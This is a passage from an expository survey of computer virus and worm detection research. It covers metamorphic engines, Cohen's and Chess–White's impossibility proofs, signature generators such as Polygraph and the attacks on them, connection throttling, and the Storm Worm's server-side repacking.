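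Most of the errors seem to have come from mistaking one kind of virus for another, which would do a user little harm. *Hunting for Metamorphic Engines* (Stamp and Wong, 2006) reports that the models distinguished all the ordinary programs, while viruses from a kit called VCL32 scored close to the NGVCK viruses. But the test used only 40 ordinary programs. Even with no errors among them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, far above Symantec's limit of 0.1 per cent.

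A simpler test worked at least as well. Wong measured how much of two programs consisted of matching runs of instruction types, and compared programs within each group:

| Group | Lowest similarity | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGVCK viruses | 1.5% | 10.1% | 21.0% |
| G2 viruses | 62.8% | 74.5% | 84.9% |
| VCL32 viruses | 34.4% | 60.6% | 92.9% |
| MPCGEN viruses | 45.0% | 62.7% | 96.6% |
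| Ordinary utilities | 13.6% | 34.7% | 93.4% |

NGVCK's viruses resembled one another less than unrelated utilities did. Three commercial scanners missed all ten that Stamp and Wong gave them, although each scanner caught viruses from at least two of the other kits. But the NGVCK viruses resembled ordinary software even less than they resembled one another. In 400 comparisons with utilities, only eight showed any similarity, and none exceeded 1.2 per cent. Stamp and Wong could therefore test files by measuring their similarity to a single NGVCK virus. On 105 programs, this detected every NGVCK virus with no false positives.

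In the abstract of their talk, Wong and Stamp concluded that evading detection through metamorphism may be harder in practice than people generally believe. To evade detection, a virus has to differ from its relatives and also resemble harmless programs, but the viruses made with NGVCK did only the first.

Zmist came closer to doing both because it mixed its code with the host's. In *Detection of Junk Instructions in Computer Viruses*, Martinsen (2008) tried to tell 46 files infected with Zmist from 152 clean Windows files by counting how often each instruction appeared, but the method failed. In one infected file the decryptor made up 59 per cent of the instructions, but in another it was 342 out of 40,663, or less than 1 per cent. At least one decryptor also used much the same instructions as clean code. Wong had avoided this problem by testing each virus as a separate program, outside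 any host.

Martinsen then looked for properties that all Zmist decryptors shared. They always saved a register's contents before using it, because Zmist had to restore the old values afterwards for the host to work properly. They also had a long stretch of code, at least 84 instructions in the samples, with no conditional jump before the decryption loop repeated. Using these and a few similar properties, Martinsen's detector found 167 of 178 decryptors, or 94 per cent. In the other 11 files, the disassembler had failed to reach the decryptor, and the detector recognised all 11 decryptors once Martinsen supplied their starting points. The test did not measure false positives.

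Junk instructions could themselves reveal a virus. In 39,638 clean files, Martinsen's software classified 0.06 per cent of instructions as junk, compared with 3 per cent in 225 files infected with Zmist. The difference was clear on average but would not identify every infection, because some of Zmist's decryptors contained no junk.

If a defender has the engine, the expected statistics can be calculated instead of learned from samples. Virus Bulletin's *Metamorphic authorship recognition using Markov models* (2008) proposes treating the engine as an author with a recognisable style. Suppose that in each generation an engine replaces instruction A with an equivalent B 20 per cent of the time, and B with A 10 per cent of the time. Whatever the original mixture was, later generations will approach one A for every two Bs. In general, if the vector v₀ holds the instruction frequencies of the original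 virus and the matrix M holds the engine's replacement probabilities, the expected frequencies after n generations are

vₙ = v₀Mⁿ

A scanner can compare these predictions with the frequencies in a suspect program. But the predictions describe only the virus, so a large host program would obscure the virus, as happened with Zmist.

### Why these viruses stayed rare

Before a metamorphic engine can rewrite a virus, it must disassemble the code and work out enough of its structure to change it safely. Lakhotia, Kapoor and Kumar (2004), in *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, called this need for analysis the "Achilles' heel" of metamorphic viruses. The next generation must analyze the new version in the same way, so the engine can't use any obfuscation that it is unable to analyze.

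The worm Netsky.Z, which was not metamorphic, altered one of its own instructions while running, so anyone who read the file without running it saw the wrong instruction. This was safe for Netsky.Z because it never had to read its own code. A metamorphic virus that used this trick would have to work out in advance what the altered instruction would be, or it would corrupt itself the next time it copied itself.

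The virus's author could leave out such disguises, mark them so that the engine recognised them, or write an algorithm to undo them. Lakhotia and colleagues argued that an antivirus program could use the same method in each case. They proposed a "reverse morpher", which would apply the virus's rules backwards to undo its changes. Analysts would first have to capture a copy and extract the rules from it, but they already needed a sample to write an ordinary signature.

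This argument applies only to viruses that carry their engine. NGVCK stayed on its user's computer, so its viruses did not contain the rules that produced them and did not have to read their own code. But a virus without an engine stops changing once it is released, so a signature from one copy can find the others.

Carrying the engine also had practical drawbacks. Someone had to write it, it made the virus much larger, and a mistake in it could ruin every later copy. Ször and Ferrie noted that even polymorphic viruses often failed to spread because of bugs. Simile accidentally destroyed some of the files it tried to infect, which Perriot and colleagues blamed on its extreme complexity. Someone who released a modified version of Simile understood the code so poorly that its on-screen message rarely appeared correctly. Still, Simile apparently caused a minor outbreak at some large companies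 in Spain, and it was on the preliminary April 2002 supplement to the WildList, a register of viruses in circulation.

Defenders also had to work hard on each virus. According to Ször and Ferrie, adding detection for a single virus that existed only in collections could slow a scanner by 5 to 15 per cent. Martinsen needed about eight months to find a way of detecting Zmist. Martinsen also cites a February 2008 test by AV-Comparatives, an organisation that evaluates antivirus products. Seven years after Zmist first appeared, only seven of the 14 products tested caught every sample of its second version, and eight caught every sample of its fourth.

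In a 2003 edition of their analysis of Simile, Perriot and colleagues wrote that complex metamorphic viruses were increasing "slowly but surely". A fast-spreading worm with such an engine would have been a more serious problem. The Hybris worm could receive new modules over the Internet, and its authors had written a metamorphic module. Ször and Ferrie reported that this module was for testing and had not been found in circulation.

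## Cohen, Chess and White, and Spinellis: proofs that no scanner is perfect

Seven years after Zmist appeared, many scanners still missed some copies of it. Better engineering could have fixed that, but it can't produce a scanner that classifies every program correctly. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved this in 1984, six years before the first polymorphic virus.

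Cohen had already seen how fast a virus could spread. In November 1983, Cohen wrote one in eight hours for a computer security seminar and tested it, with permission, on a shared Unix machine. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) reports that each of five trials gave the attacker full control of the system in under an hour, and the fastest took less than five minutes. The administrators then banned further experiments.

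### A program that does the opposite

Under Cohen's definition, a program that never infects other programs is not a virus, however much it looks like one. The definition does not depend on harm, which keeps it precise, because people disagree about what counts as malicious. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which could be malware or an ad blocker that the owner wants.

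A perfect detector would accept any program, always finish, and return "virus" for viruses and "not a virus" for everything else. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, assumed that such a detector existed and derived a contradiction:

1. Call the perfect detector D.
2. Write a program P that runs D on P's own code.
3. If D returns "virus", P exits without infecting anything. If D returns "not a virus", P infects another file.
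4. In the first case P is not a virus, and in the second case it is. D is wrong either way.

The argument works for any detector D, so no detector is perfect. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

Selçuk, Orhan and Batur recount in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* that Franz Steinparz found a small flaw in this proof in 1991. If D is a virus, P infects something just by running D, so the answer "virus" is correct. Cohen had published a more formal proof in 1989 that relied on Turing's work on the halting problem.

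Evans gives a version of this second proof, in which a larger program runs any chosen program Q and then infects a file. The larger program reaches the infection only if Q finishes, so a perfect virus detector could reveal whether Q finishes. Turing proved that no program can do this for every Q. Q might infect files itself and then run forever, so Evans redirects everything Q writes to a temporary copy of the file system.

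The theorem still applies if the scanner runs the suspect program in an emulator, because the program may infect a file just after the point where the emulator stops.

Cohen used a similar contradiction to show that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Suppose a procedure E could. Then a virus could have two versions that are identical except for one line, in which each runs E on the pair. If E returns "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If E returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave alike. So code normalisation, which reduced different copies of Simile to a common form, can't do the same for every pair of equivalent programs.

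Cohen's theorem still lets a defender respond to any given virus, and Cohen concluded that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected". A new detector can easily recognise P, because P runs the old detector and not the new one. Someone can then write another program that runs the new detector. Cohen's example virus put the line 1234567 at the top of each infected file to avoid infecting it twice. A scanner could look for that line, but the virus writer could change it to 123456.

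### One virus that defeats every exact detector

In 2000, the year before Zombie released Zmist, David Chess and Steve White of IBM presented a proof that this conclusion fails if the detector must never make a mistake.

Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, define a virus as a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others, directly or through a chain of copies. The set must include every program that could be added without breaking this condition. A virus that never changes is a set of one program that outputs itself, while a changing virus is a larger set. To detect a virus, an algorithm must finish on every program and return "true" only for the members of the set, and for all of them.

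Their example, W, consists of a main routine and a test, which is a subroutine that returns true or false. In the original copy the test always returns false. The main routine works as follows:

1. It runs the test on the copy's own code.
2. If the test returns true, the program exits.
3. If the test returns false, the program replaces the test with a random program, spreads in that form and exits.

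Any proposed detector C for W is a program, so W can by chance produce a copy that has C as its test. If C returns true for this copy, the copy exits without spreading, so it isn't a virus and C has produced a false positive. If C returns false, the copy spreads and its descendants can include the original version of W, so the copy belongs to the set and C has missed it.

Some definitions of an algorithm don't allow random choices, so Chess and White also built a version of their virus without them. Each copy carries a number one higher than the copy that made it, and each number stands for a different program. Every possible program therefore becomes the test in some copy.

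The difference from Cohen's theorem lies in the order of two phrases, "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃):

- Cohen: ∀ algorithm A, ∃ virus V such that A does not detect V.
- Chess and White: ∃ virus V such that, ∀ algorithm A, A does not detect V.

Cohen's proof used a different virus for each detector, but W defeats them all. Even an analyst who has captured W and understands it completely can't write a program that detects W without error.

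The definition may seem too strict because it faults a scanner for reporting W in a file infected with a different virus, even though the file is infected. Chess and White therefore considered "loose" detection. A loose detector must return true for every program infected with W and must not return true for an uninfected program. It may give either answer for a program infected with another virus.

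The proof still works for loose detection because it never involves a virus other than W. The copy that contains C either spreads, which makes it an instance of W, or exits, in which case it isn't infected with any virus. Loose detection requires the right answer in both cases, and C gives the wrong answer in both.

W would be a poor virus in practice, because a random program in place of the test will often run forever or return true, and then the copy doesn't spread. W would also be easy to find, because it replaces only the test and leaves the main routine unchanged. A scanner that searched for the main routine and ignored the test would find every copy that W makes in this way, along with some programs that exit or get stuck instead of spreading. Chess and White accept that no user would object to false positives like these.

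Chess and White describe acceptable detection as finding every copy of a virus that can spread, and preferably minor variants too, while flagging very few of the innocent programs that exist on real computers. No one minded that scanners of the time would have flagged an enormous number of harmless files that nobody had created. Chess and White had no formal definition of acceptable detection and suggested that theorists work on one.

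### Turning a logic puzzle into a virus

The proofs by Cohen and by Chess and White apply to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states so, as Evans points out, one could in principle simulate a program for as many steps as there are states. If the program hasn't finished by then, it must have repeated a state and will never finish. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. The practical question for real machines is therefore how long an exact answer takes.

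Diomidis Spinellis studied the detection of known viruses of bounded length. If such a virus contains a fixed pattern of M bytes, a scanner can search a file of N bytes for it in at most N + M steps. He proved in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (2003) that the task can be much harder if the virus changes.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is fast to check once someone supplies the solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists.

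One NP-complete problem is satisfiability. It takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and asks whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Spinellis uses this small example:

(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀

Setting x₀ to false and x₁ to true satisfies it. With two variables there are only four combinations to try, but with N variables there are 2ᴺ.

To turn this puzzle into a question about viruses, Spinellis constructed a virus that tries one combination in each generation. Every copy contains the formula, a flag and a counter. The flag records whether any combination so far has satisfied the formula. In the original copy the flag is false and the counter is 0. Each copy then produces the next one:

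1. It writes its counter in binary and reads the digits as values for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. It works out whether these values satisfy the formula.
3. It sets the new copy's flag to true if they do, or if its own flag was already true.
4. It sets the new copy's counter one higher than its own, unless the counter has already reached 2ᴺ.

For the example formula, the first four generations go like this:

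| Parent's counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | New copy's flag | New copy's counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false | 1 |
| 1 | true | false | false | false | 2 |
| 2 | false | true | true | true | 3 |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | 4 |

Suppose an exact detector is given a program with the flag set to true and the counter set to 4, and must decide whether it descends from the original copy. The correct answer is yes, because one of the combinations satisfied the formula. If none had, the flag would still have been false when the counter reached 4, and the correct answer would have been no. The detector's answer therefore also determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

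The question is easy to write down even for a large formula. With 50 variables, the virus needs only the formula, a flag and a 51-bit counter, but it would take more than a quadrillion generations to try every combination. A fast exact detector would have to find the answer without following every generation, and the same method would then solve satisfiability quickly.

Until recently, many researchers assumed that a standard form of satisfiability takes exponential time, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so NP-completeness alone no longer suggests exponential running time. Whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions, the P versus NP question, remains open. The refutation doesn't help scanners. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*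 that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

Spinellis also described a much easier way to detect this virus. Every copy contains the same replication rule, so a scanner can report any program with that rule and ignore the flag and counter. Scan time grows only in proportion to the program's length. The scanner will wrongly report some programs that don't descend from the original, such as one with a formula that can't be satisfied and its flag set to true. But that program also copies itself, so the scanner is wrong only about its ancestry.

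This shortcut depends on the virus having a long feature that stays constant. Spinellis asked whether viruses like Simile might eventually change so much that scanners would have to either miss them or flag large amounts of legitimate data. For example, a disk with 18 gigabytes of music files would probably contain any given four-byte pattern.

### What the proofs allow

The theorems of Cohen and of Chess and White rule out a detector that always returns an answer and is never wrong, but they don't limit how rare a detector's errors can be. Each proof constructs a program for which the detector fails, which may be one that nobody would ever write. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and Selçuk and colleagues note that typical cases may have efficient solutions. Only tests like Bontchev's and Wong's can show how often a scanner fails in practice.

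However, a virus writer who has a copy of the scanner can keep revising a virus until the scanner misses it, without using the self-reference in Cohen's proof. A low error rate on existing viruses is therefore weak evidence that the scanner will catch a new virus whose author has tested it against the same product.

Cohen suggested accepting both false positives and misses to catch a large number of viruses. A system could raise an alarm when a program did something unusual more often than a set threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could keep the virus below it, but the virus would then spread more slowly.

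A detector can also return "unknown" if it runs out of time on Cohen's contradictory program, and the computer can block any program that the detector hasn't cleared. This can in principle keep out every virus, but it also blocks harmless programs that are too difficult to analyse.

Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool, built by Christodorescu and others, that returns either "yes" or "don't know". It compares a program with templates of malicious behaviour, such as a decryption loop or mass mailing. In tests it caught all 14 variants of the email worms Netsky and Bagle but none of the seven variants of the worm Sober, because the prototype couldn't match calls to a Visual Basic library. It raised no false alarms on a set of harmless programs, but it failed to disassemble 2.22 per cent of them. A computer set to block anything the tool couldn't disassemble would have blocked about one harmless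 program in 45.

A list of approved programs avoids the undecidable question because the computer doesn't have to work out what a program would do. The computer stores a hash of each program that it may run and blocks everything else. Checking a hash is quick and always gives an answer. A virus doesn't benefit from changing its code, because none of its new forms is on the list. If the virus infects an approved program, that program's hash changes, and the computer stops running it.

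Deciding what to approve is difficult. Spinellis points out that comparing programs with known good versions requires starting with a clean system and can't be used to judge software of unknown origin. The person who keeps the list can rely on a program's origin or reject anything doubtful, but may still approve something malicious. Even reading the source code may not be enough. Cohen describes a compiler, designed by Ken Thompson, that could add a backdoor to the Unix login program whenever it compiled that program. The compiler could also insert the code that did this into new versions of itself, even though their source code looked clean.

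An approved program may also run instructions that aren't on the list. Cohen observed that there is no fundamental distinction between programs and data, since an interpreter can treat text as a program. A BASIC interpreter, for example, may never change while the programs it runs infect one another. Office macro viruses later spread this way through documents. Spinellis adds buffer overflows, in which a file or message contains more data than a carelessly written program has reserved space for. The excess overwrites part of the program's memory and can make the computer execute some of the data as code.

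Cohen identified two defences that provably work without recognising the virus. One is to remove the ability to alter or interpret programs, as in a mail system that can only display messages. The other is isolation, which Cohen considered unacceptable for people who want to benefit from one another's work. A milder form of isolation divides a system into parts that can't exchange information, so a virus can't spread beyond the part where it starts, however much its code changes.

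## Polygraph and the attempt to filter changing worms from the network

Cleaning and patching machines is too slow to stop a fast worm. On 19 July 2001, the Code Red v2 worm infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours, and sixteen days passed before most of their owners had fixed the flaw it used. To contain such a worm, defenders have to block its traffic before it reaches the next machine.

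Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated how quickly they would have to act. Their model had 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the Internet's 2³² possible addresses, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. While most vulnerable machines are still clean, one infected machine therefore infects others at an average rate of

β = 10 × 360,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.00084 per second,

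or about one every 20 minutes. A defence succeeded if it kept infections below 1 per cent after 24 hours in 95 per cent of simulated outbreaks. The average outbreak would have been too lenient a standard, because a worm that finds a few victims early by luck spreads much faster.

In the simulation, having every machine block the addresses of infected machines stopped the worm only if each new address reached everyone within 20 minutes, the average time an infected machine needs to find its next victim. If the machines instead filtered traffic by content, using a signature of the worm, the signature could take two hours to reach them. One signature blocks every infected machine at once, while a list of addresses needs a new entry for each. Two hours is soon enough because each machine infected at the start leads to only about 420 others in that time, or 0.1 per cent of the vulnerable machines.

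Faster worms leave less time to react. To hold infections to 10 per cent against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, address blocking had to start within three minutes and content filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes.

These figures assume that every machine has a filter. Moore and colleagues also ran the simulation on a map of the real Internet. With filters at the edge of three quarters of customer networks and a two-hour reaction, Code Red still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest Internet providers kept it below 5 per cent, because much of other networks' traffic passes through them. But a worm that tried 100 addresses a second infected at least 18 per cent even with filters at the 100 largest providers, however fast they reacted. It could still spread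 because about one path in a hundred between vulnerable machines avoided all of those providers.

Content filtering did so well only because the simulated worm never changed. A footnote in the paper points out that if every copy needed its own signature, filtering content would work no better than blocking addresses, so the two hours would shrink to 20 minutes.

### Signatures from repeated traffic

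In 2003 people still wrote worm signatures by hand, which took hours or days. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) describes Earlybird, a system that generated them automatically. It searched the traffic of about 5,000 machines at the University of California, San Diego, for recurring strings of bytes. Once a string had appeared three times, Earlybird counted how many different machines had sent it and how many had received it, because a spreading worm has to carry the same string from many senders to many receivers and ordinary traffic rarely does. If both counts reached 30, Earlybird reported the string as a signature.

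Earlybird found a signature for Slammer, a very fast worm of January 2003, within five seconds. In May 2004 it detected Kibvu.B, a less active worm, after 37 infection attempts in 40 minutes and before any public report. Most of its false positives were standard headers in web and mail traffic, which the researchers put on a list of exceptions. It also flagged spam and popular files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which many machines send pieces of the same file to many others.

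Kim and Karp (2004) built Autograph, which first picked out suspicious senders, those that had tried to reach several addresses where nothing answered. It then cut their messages into blocks and adopted the most frequent blocks as signatures. Block boundaries depended on the content, so inserting a byte changed only the blocks near it. With the right settings, Autograph's signatures matched every known worm in a day of real web traffic and nothing else, although Kim and Karp tested them on the same traffic that had produced them.

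Both systems needed one string that was the same in every copy and long enough to be rare elsewhere. To simulate a changing worm, Kim and Karp replaced Code Red II's filler and program code with random bytes, leaving only a web command and a 56-byte sequence fixed. Autograph could still find a signature if it used short blocks, at the risk of more false positives. But a worm's copies could have no shared sequence longer than four bytes, which Kim and Karp considered too short for a safe signature.

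When Newsome, Karp and Song published *Polygraph* in 2005, no one had reported a polymorphic or metamorphic Internet worm. They called this "pure serendipity", since virus writers routinely used polymorphism and anyone could download a mutation engine. Their work and the replies to it therefore concern worms that researchers made for testing.

### What an attack cannot change

A worm writer has less freedom than a virus writer, who can alter every byte of a program as long as it still works. The worm's message must trigger a particular flaw in a particular server. Many worms used buffer overflows, in which an overlong message typically overwrites a return address, the memory location where the server will continue, so that the server runs the attacker's code.

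Two parts of a worm's attack message are hard to vary. One is the wording that leads the server to the faulty part of its program, such as the GET at the start of a web request. The other is the new return address, which must point to the attacker's code or to a suitable instruction in a system library. For the kind of jump that Code Red used, only six addresses worked on both the original Windows 2000 and its first service pack. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen flaws and found that nearly all required the attack to include some fixed content.

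The trouble is that each fixed fragment is either common or very short. An attack on one flaw in the Apache web server must contain GET, HTTP/1.1, the word Host twice and two particular bytes of a return address. Ordinary web requests are full of the words, and the two bytes can turn up by chance in an uploaded file. A request that contains all of them is much rarer. Polygraph, the program that Newsome and colleagues wrote, therefore combined fragments into three kinds of signature:

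- A conjunction signature matches a message that contains all the fragments, in any order.
- A token-subsequence signature also requires them to appear in a fixed order.
- A Bayes signature gives each fragment a score and matches if the scores of the fragments present add up to more than a threshold. A worm can therefore lack some of the fragments and still match.

The score in a Bayes signature is the logarithm of a ratio,

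score = log (share of suspicious messages with the fragment / share of normal messages with it),

so a fragment that is equally common in both counts for nothing.

Polygraph finds fragments that occur in a fixed order by lining up two messages, then lining up the result with a third, and so on. Each matching byte adds one point and each gap between fragments subtracts 0.8. Suppose two messages share the letters o, n, e and z, separated by other characters, and also the unbroken word "two". The four letters score 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the word scores 3, so Polygraph keeps the word. The word is the better choice because a random message of 1,000 bytes has a 55 per cent chance of containing the four letters in order, but only about one chance in 17,000 of containing "two".

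### The test

Newsome and colleagues built polymorphic versions of attacks on three real flaws, two in web servers and one in BIND, a program that looks up Internet names. They assumed a perfect mutation engine, so they randomized every byte that could change without breaking the attack. Real engines varied their output less. When the researchers ran an engine called Clet 100 times on the same code, the decryptors it produced still shared several byte strings.

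Polygraph measured false positives on 125,301 recorded web connections and a million domain name look-ups. It included the best single-string signature for comparison.

| Signature | False positives, Apache attack | False positives, BIND attack |
|---|---|---|
| Longest common string | 92.5% | 0.33% |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Token-subsequence | 0.0008% | 0% |
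| Bayes | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

None of these signatures missed a copy of the worm. The longest string common to all the Apache attacks was "HTTP/1.1" followed by a line break, so it matched nearly all web traffic. The token-subsequence signature matched about one harmless connection in the whole web recording, the conjunction signature about three, and the best single string about ten. The Bayes signatures did no better than a single string because the return address alone could pass their thresholds.

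Polygraph needed only three copies of a worm to derive a signature that matched others. With two, the signature included strings that those copies shared by accident, so it matched no others. Polygraph could derive a signature from 100 copies in under ten seconds if it knew they were all the same worm. When it had to sort worms from harmless messages first, 25 samples took up to ten minutes. Ten minutes would have been fast enough for Code Red, but not for a worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second.

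How well the method works depends on the flaw the worm exploits, and three flaws are a small sample. Singh and colleagues pointed out that some flaws are in programs for encrypted connections, whose traffic a network filter can't read. A worm can also spread over encrypted connections without such a flaw, as one did among modified iPhones in 2009 by logging in with a default password.

The fixed fragments matter more because the rest of an attack offers little to match. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) studied the decryptors that polymorphic attacks carry. They concluded that decryptors vary too widely for any known method to model them with string signatures or statistics, and that defenders would do better to model normal traffic. Their evidence was empirical, unlike the impossibility proofs of Cohen and others, and it concerned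 the attacker's code, which Polygraph had already treated as random.

### Misleading the learner

A worm's author can also attack the process that derives signatures, because that process learns from samples the author writes. Newsome and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They expected harmless messages to enter the suspicious pool by mistake, so Polygraph grouped similar messages before deriving conjunction and token-subsequence signatures. At each step it merged the two groups whose common signature would match the fewest normal messages. In their tests, this method still found the right signature when 50 of 55 suspicious messages were harmless. The Bayes method, which used no grouping, failed once harmless messages made up more than 80 per cent of the pool.

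Those harmless messages were random, whereas the worm designed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) sends a deliberate decoy with each attack. The decoy repeats some of the attack's random filler but omits the fragments needed to exploit the flaw. Long strings rarely recur in normal traffic by chance, so 40 bytes of shared filler look far more distinctive than a four-byte return address. Polygraph then groups each attack with its own decoy instead of with the other attacks, and produces a signature for filler that will never appear again. Even one decoy per attack makes the pool 50 per cent noise, which could be enough to prevent Polygraph from reliably producing a useful signature.

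A defender can keep such decoys out by sending suspicious messages to a closely monitored server and learning only from those that take it over. This is slow, but the defender has to do it only for the samples used for learning. *Paragraph* (2006), by Newsome, Karp and Song, who also created Polygraph, showed that a worm can mislead the learner even with this precaution.

Their worm carries extra strings that it doesn't need. Suppose there are α of them and each copy includes each string with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about αpˢ of the strings have appeared in every sample, so the conjunction signature requires them all. A new copy escapes if it lacks any one of them, which happens with probability

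1 − p^(αpˢ)

With 400 strings and p = 0.995, this gives:

| Copies the learner has seen | Unneeded strings in the signature | New copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 380 | 85% |
| 100 | 242 | 70% |
| 500 | 33 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1% |

The signature eventually becomes accurate, but only after hundreds of samples instead of three, and the worm spreads in the meantime. Newsome and colleagues calculated that attacks of this kind could let a worm reach 33 per cent of vulnerable machines when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5 per cent.

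A better learner can reduce the damage but not eliminate it. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves a minimum number of mistakes for every pattern-extraction method that works under assumptions similar to Polygraph's. Suppose a worm contains 1,024 equally rare strings, only one of which the attack needs, and the next message contains half of them. The needed string could be in either half, so the learner can be wrong whether it labels the message a worm or harmless, and 512 candidates remain. The attacker can repeat this ten times before one string is left. A cautious learner that always requires every string it has seen does much worse, because the worm can drop the unneeded strings one at a time and escape 1,023 signatures in a row. The bounds are weaker when the attacker has fewer convincing decoys, so they don't mean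 that learning always fails.

### Describing the flaw instead of the worm

All these attacks work because the learner treats a message as a string of bytes and can't tell which bytes matter. A defender can find that out by studying the vulnerable server. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) proposed deriving a signature from the flaw that a sample attack exploits, instead of from the attack's bytes. This vulnerability signature matches every message that exploits the flaw, even if a metamorphic worm sends it.

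Singh and colleagues suggest that a vulnerability signature for Slammer, for example, might match any message of more than 100 bytes sent to port 1434, the numbered channel through which the worm reached its victims. Rewriting all the worm's code or adding decoys would not evade this rule, because it checks only length and destination. The filter also doesn't have to work out what the code would do, which is the difficulty with Cohen's perfect detector.

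A rule as crude as this may also block legitimate messages, and a more exact one takes longer to check. Either kind covers only one flaw, so if the worm's author finds another, defenders need a new signature, just as they would need a new patch. But once they know about a flaw, they can install the filter before any worm exploits it, so it doesn't matter how fast the worm spreads.

### Limiting new connections

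A fast worm contacts as many different machines as it can, while an ordinary computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently. Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard therefore proposed, in *Throttling Viruses* (2002), limiting the rate at which a computer can connect to new machines. This approach requires no knowledge of the worm or the flaw it exploits.

Twycross and Williamson (2003) put the idea into practice in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*. Their program ran on each protected computer, kept a list of five recent destinations, and let connections to those through at once. It queued all other connections and released those to one destination each second. If the queue reached 100, the program blocked all further connections. A false alarm therefore usually delayed the user only briefly, and the throttle never misidentified the normal traffic that the researchers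 had recorded at Hewlett-Packard as a worm's.

A worm that tries *v* new addresses a second adds about *v* − 1 to the queue each second, so the throttle should stop it after roughly

100 / (v − 1) seconds.

By calculation, the throttle should take 5.3 seconds to stop a test worm that tries 20 addresses a second. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.44 seconds, during which five connections got out. The throttle stopped the real worm Nimda in a quarter of a second, after one connection, and Slammer in a fiftieth of a second, before it made any.

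The throttle protects other machines, since it acts on a computer that the worm has already infected. On a test network of 16 machines, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes when no throttles were installed. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines cut the worm's traffic but did not slow its spread. With throttles on three quarters, Nimda reached only about half of the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it did not spread. A company can install the throttle on every computer it owns, but nobody can do that for the whole Internet. A worm with full control of a machine might also switch the throttle off, which is one reason to limit connections within the network instead, as Singh and colleagues suggested.

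A worm can evade the throttle by slowing down, but not by changing its code. If it contacts only one new address a second, the throttle's queue never grows. In Moore and colleagues' model, a Code Red that kept to this limit would take ten times as long to spread, so starting from one machine it would infect half of the vulnerable ones in about 42 hours instead of four. That gives defenders an extra day and a half to write a signature or a patch, if they notice the worm.

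Even that delay depends on the worm picking addresses at random, since only about one in 12,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine. A worm that carried a list of vulnerable machines and divided it among its copies would waste no attempts. If each copy infected one machine a second, infections would double every second and reach 360,000 in about 19 seconds, without any copy exceeding the limit. A worm can also be slow because of how it works. The later Toronto worm, for example, is an agent that has to work out a new attack for each machine.

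## The Storm Worm and the turn to behavioural detection

Unlike Code Red, which broke into servers without anyone's help, the Storm Worm needed people to open an email attachment or follow a link. It was one of the most successful pieces of malware of 2007, and was named after an email sent that January with the subject line "230 dead as storm batters Europe". As Enright, Voelker and colleagues point out in *Storm*, it was a mixture of worm, trojan and bot rather than a true worm. A bot is a program that lets someone control an infected computer remotely, and a botnet is a network of such computers. Storm's botnet sent spam, including the messages that recruited new machines. In *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008) report that at times it produced more than 10 per cent of all the spam received at their decoy addresses.

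### Moving the engine to the server

The attackers behind Storm disguised it with a packer called Tibs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that unpacks it when it runs. This routine is equivalent to a polymorphic virus's decryptor. MtE and its successors travelled inside the viruses that used them, but the Tibs engine stayed with the attackers and kept producing new files for people to download. With this technique, called server-side polymorphism, each victim received one packed file that could not produce another.

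*Peerbot* (Florio and Ciubotariu, 2007) reported in early 2007 that the attackers might repack the program every hour, and that a small script could do this at almost no cost. Later observers saw faster changes. *Exploring the evolutionary patterns of Tibs-packed executables* (Mathur and Kapoor, 2007) reported a new file about every 15 minutes, and Holz and colleagues found one every minute. Dark Reading's *Storm Darkens Christmas, Takes Aim at New Year's* reported that the security company Prevx counted 166 repacked versions in ten hours around Christmas.

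Like the viruses made with NGVCK, Storm files did not carry the engine that generated them, so a signature from one file could find every copy of that file. But the signature usually reached users too late. If the server issues a new file every 15 minutes and a signature takes two hours to reach users, the server will have issued eight more files by then.

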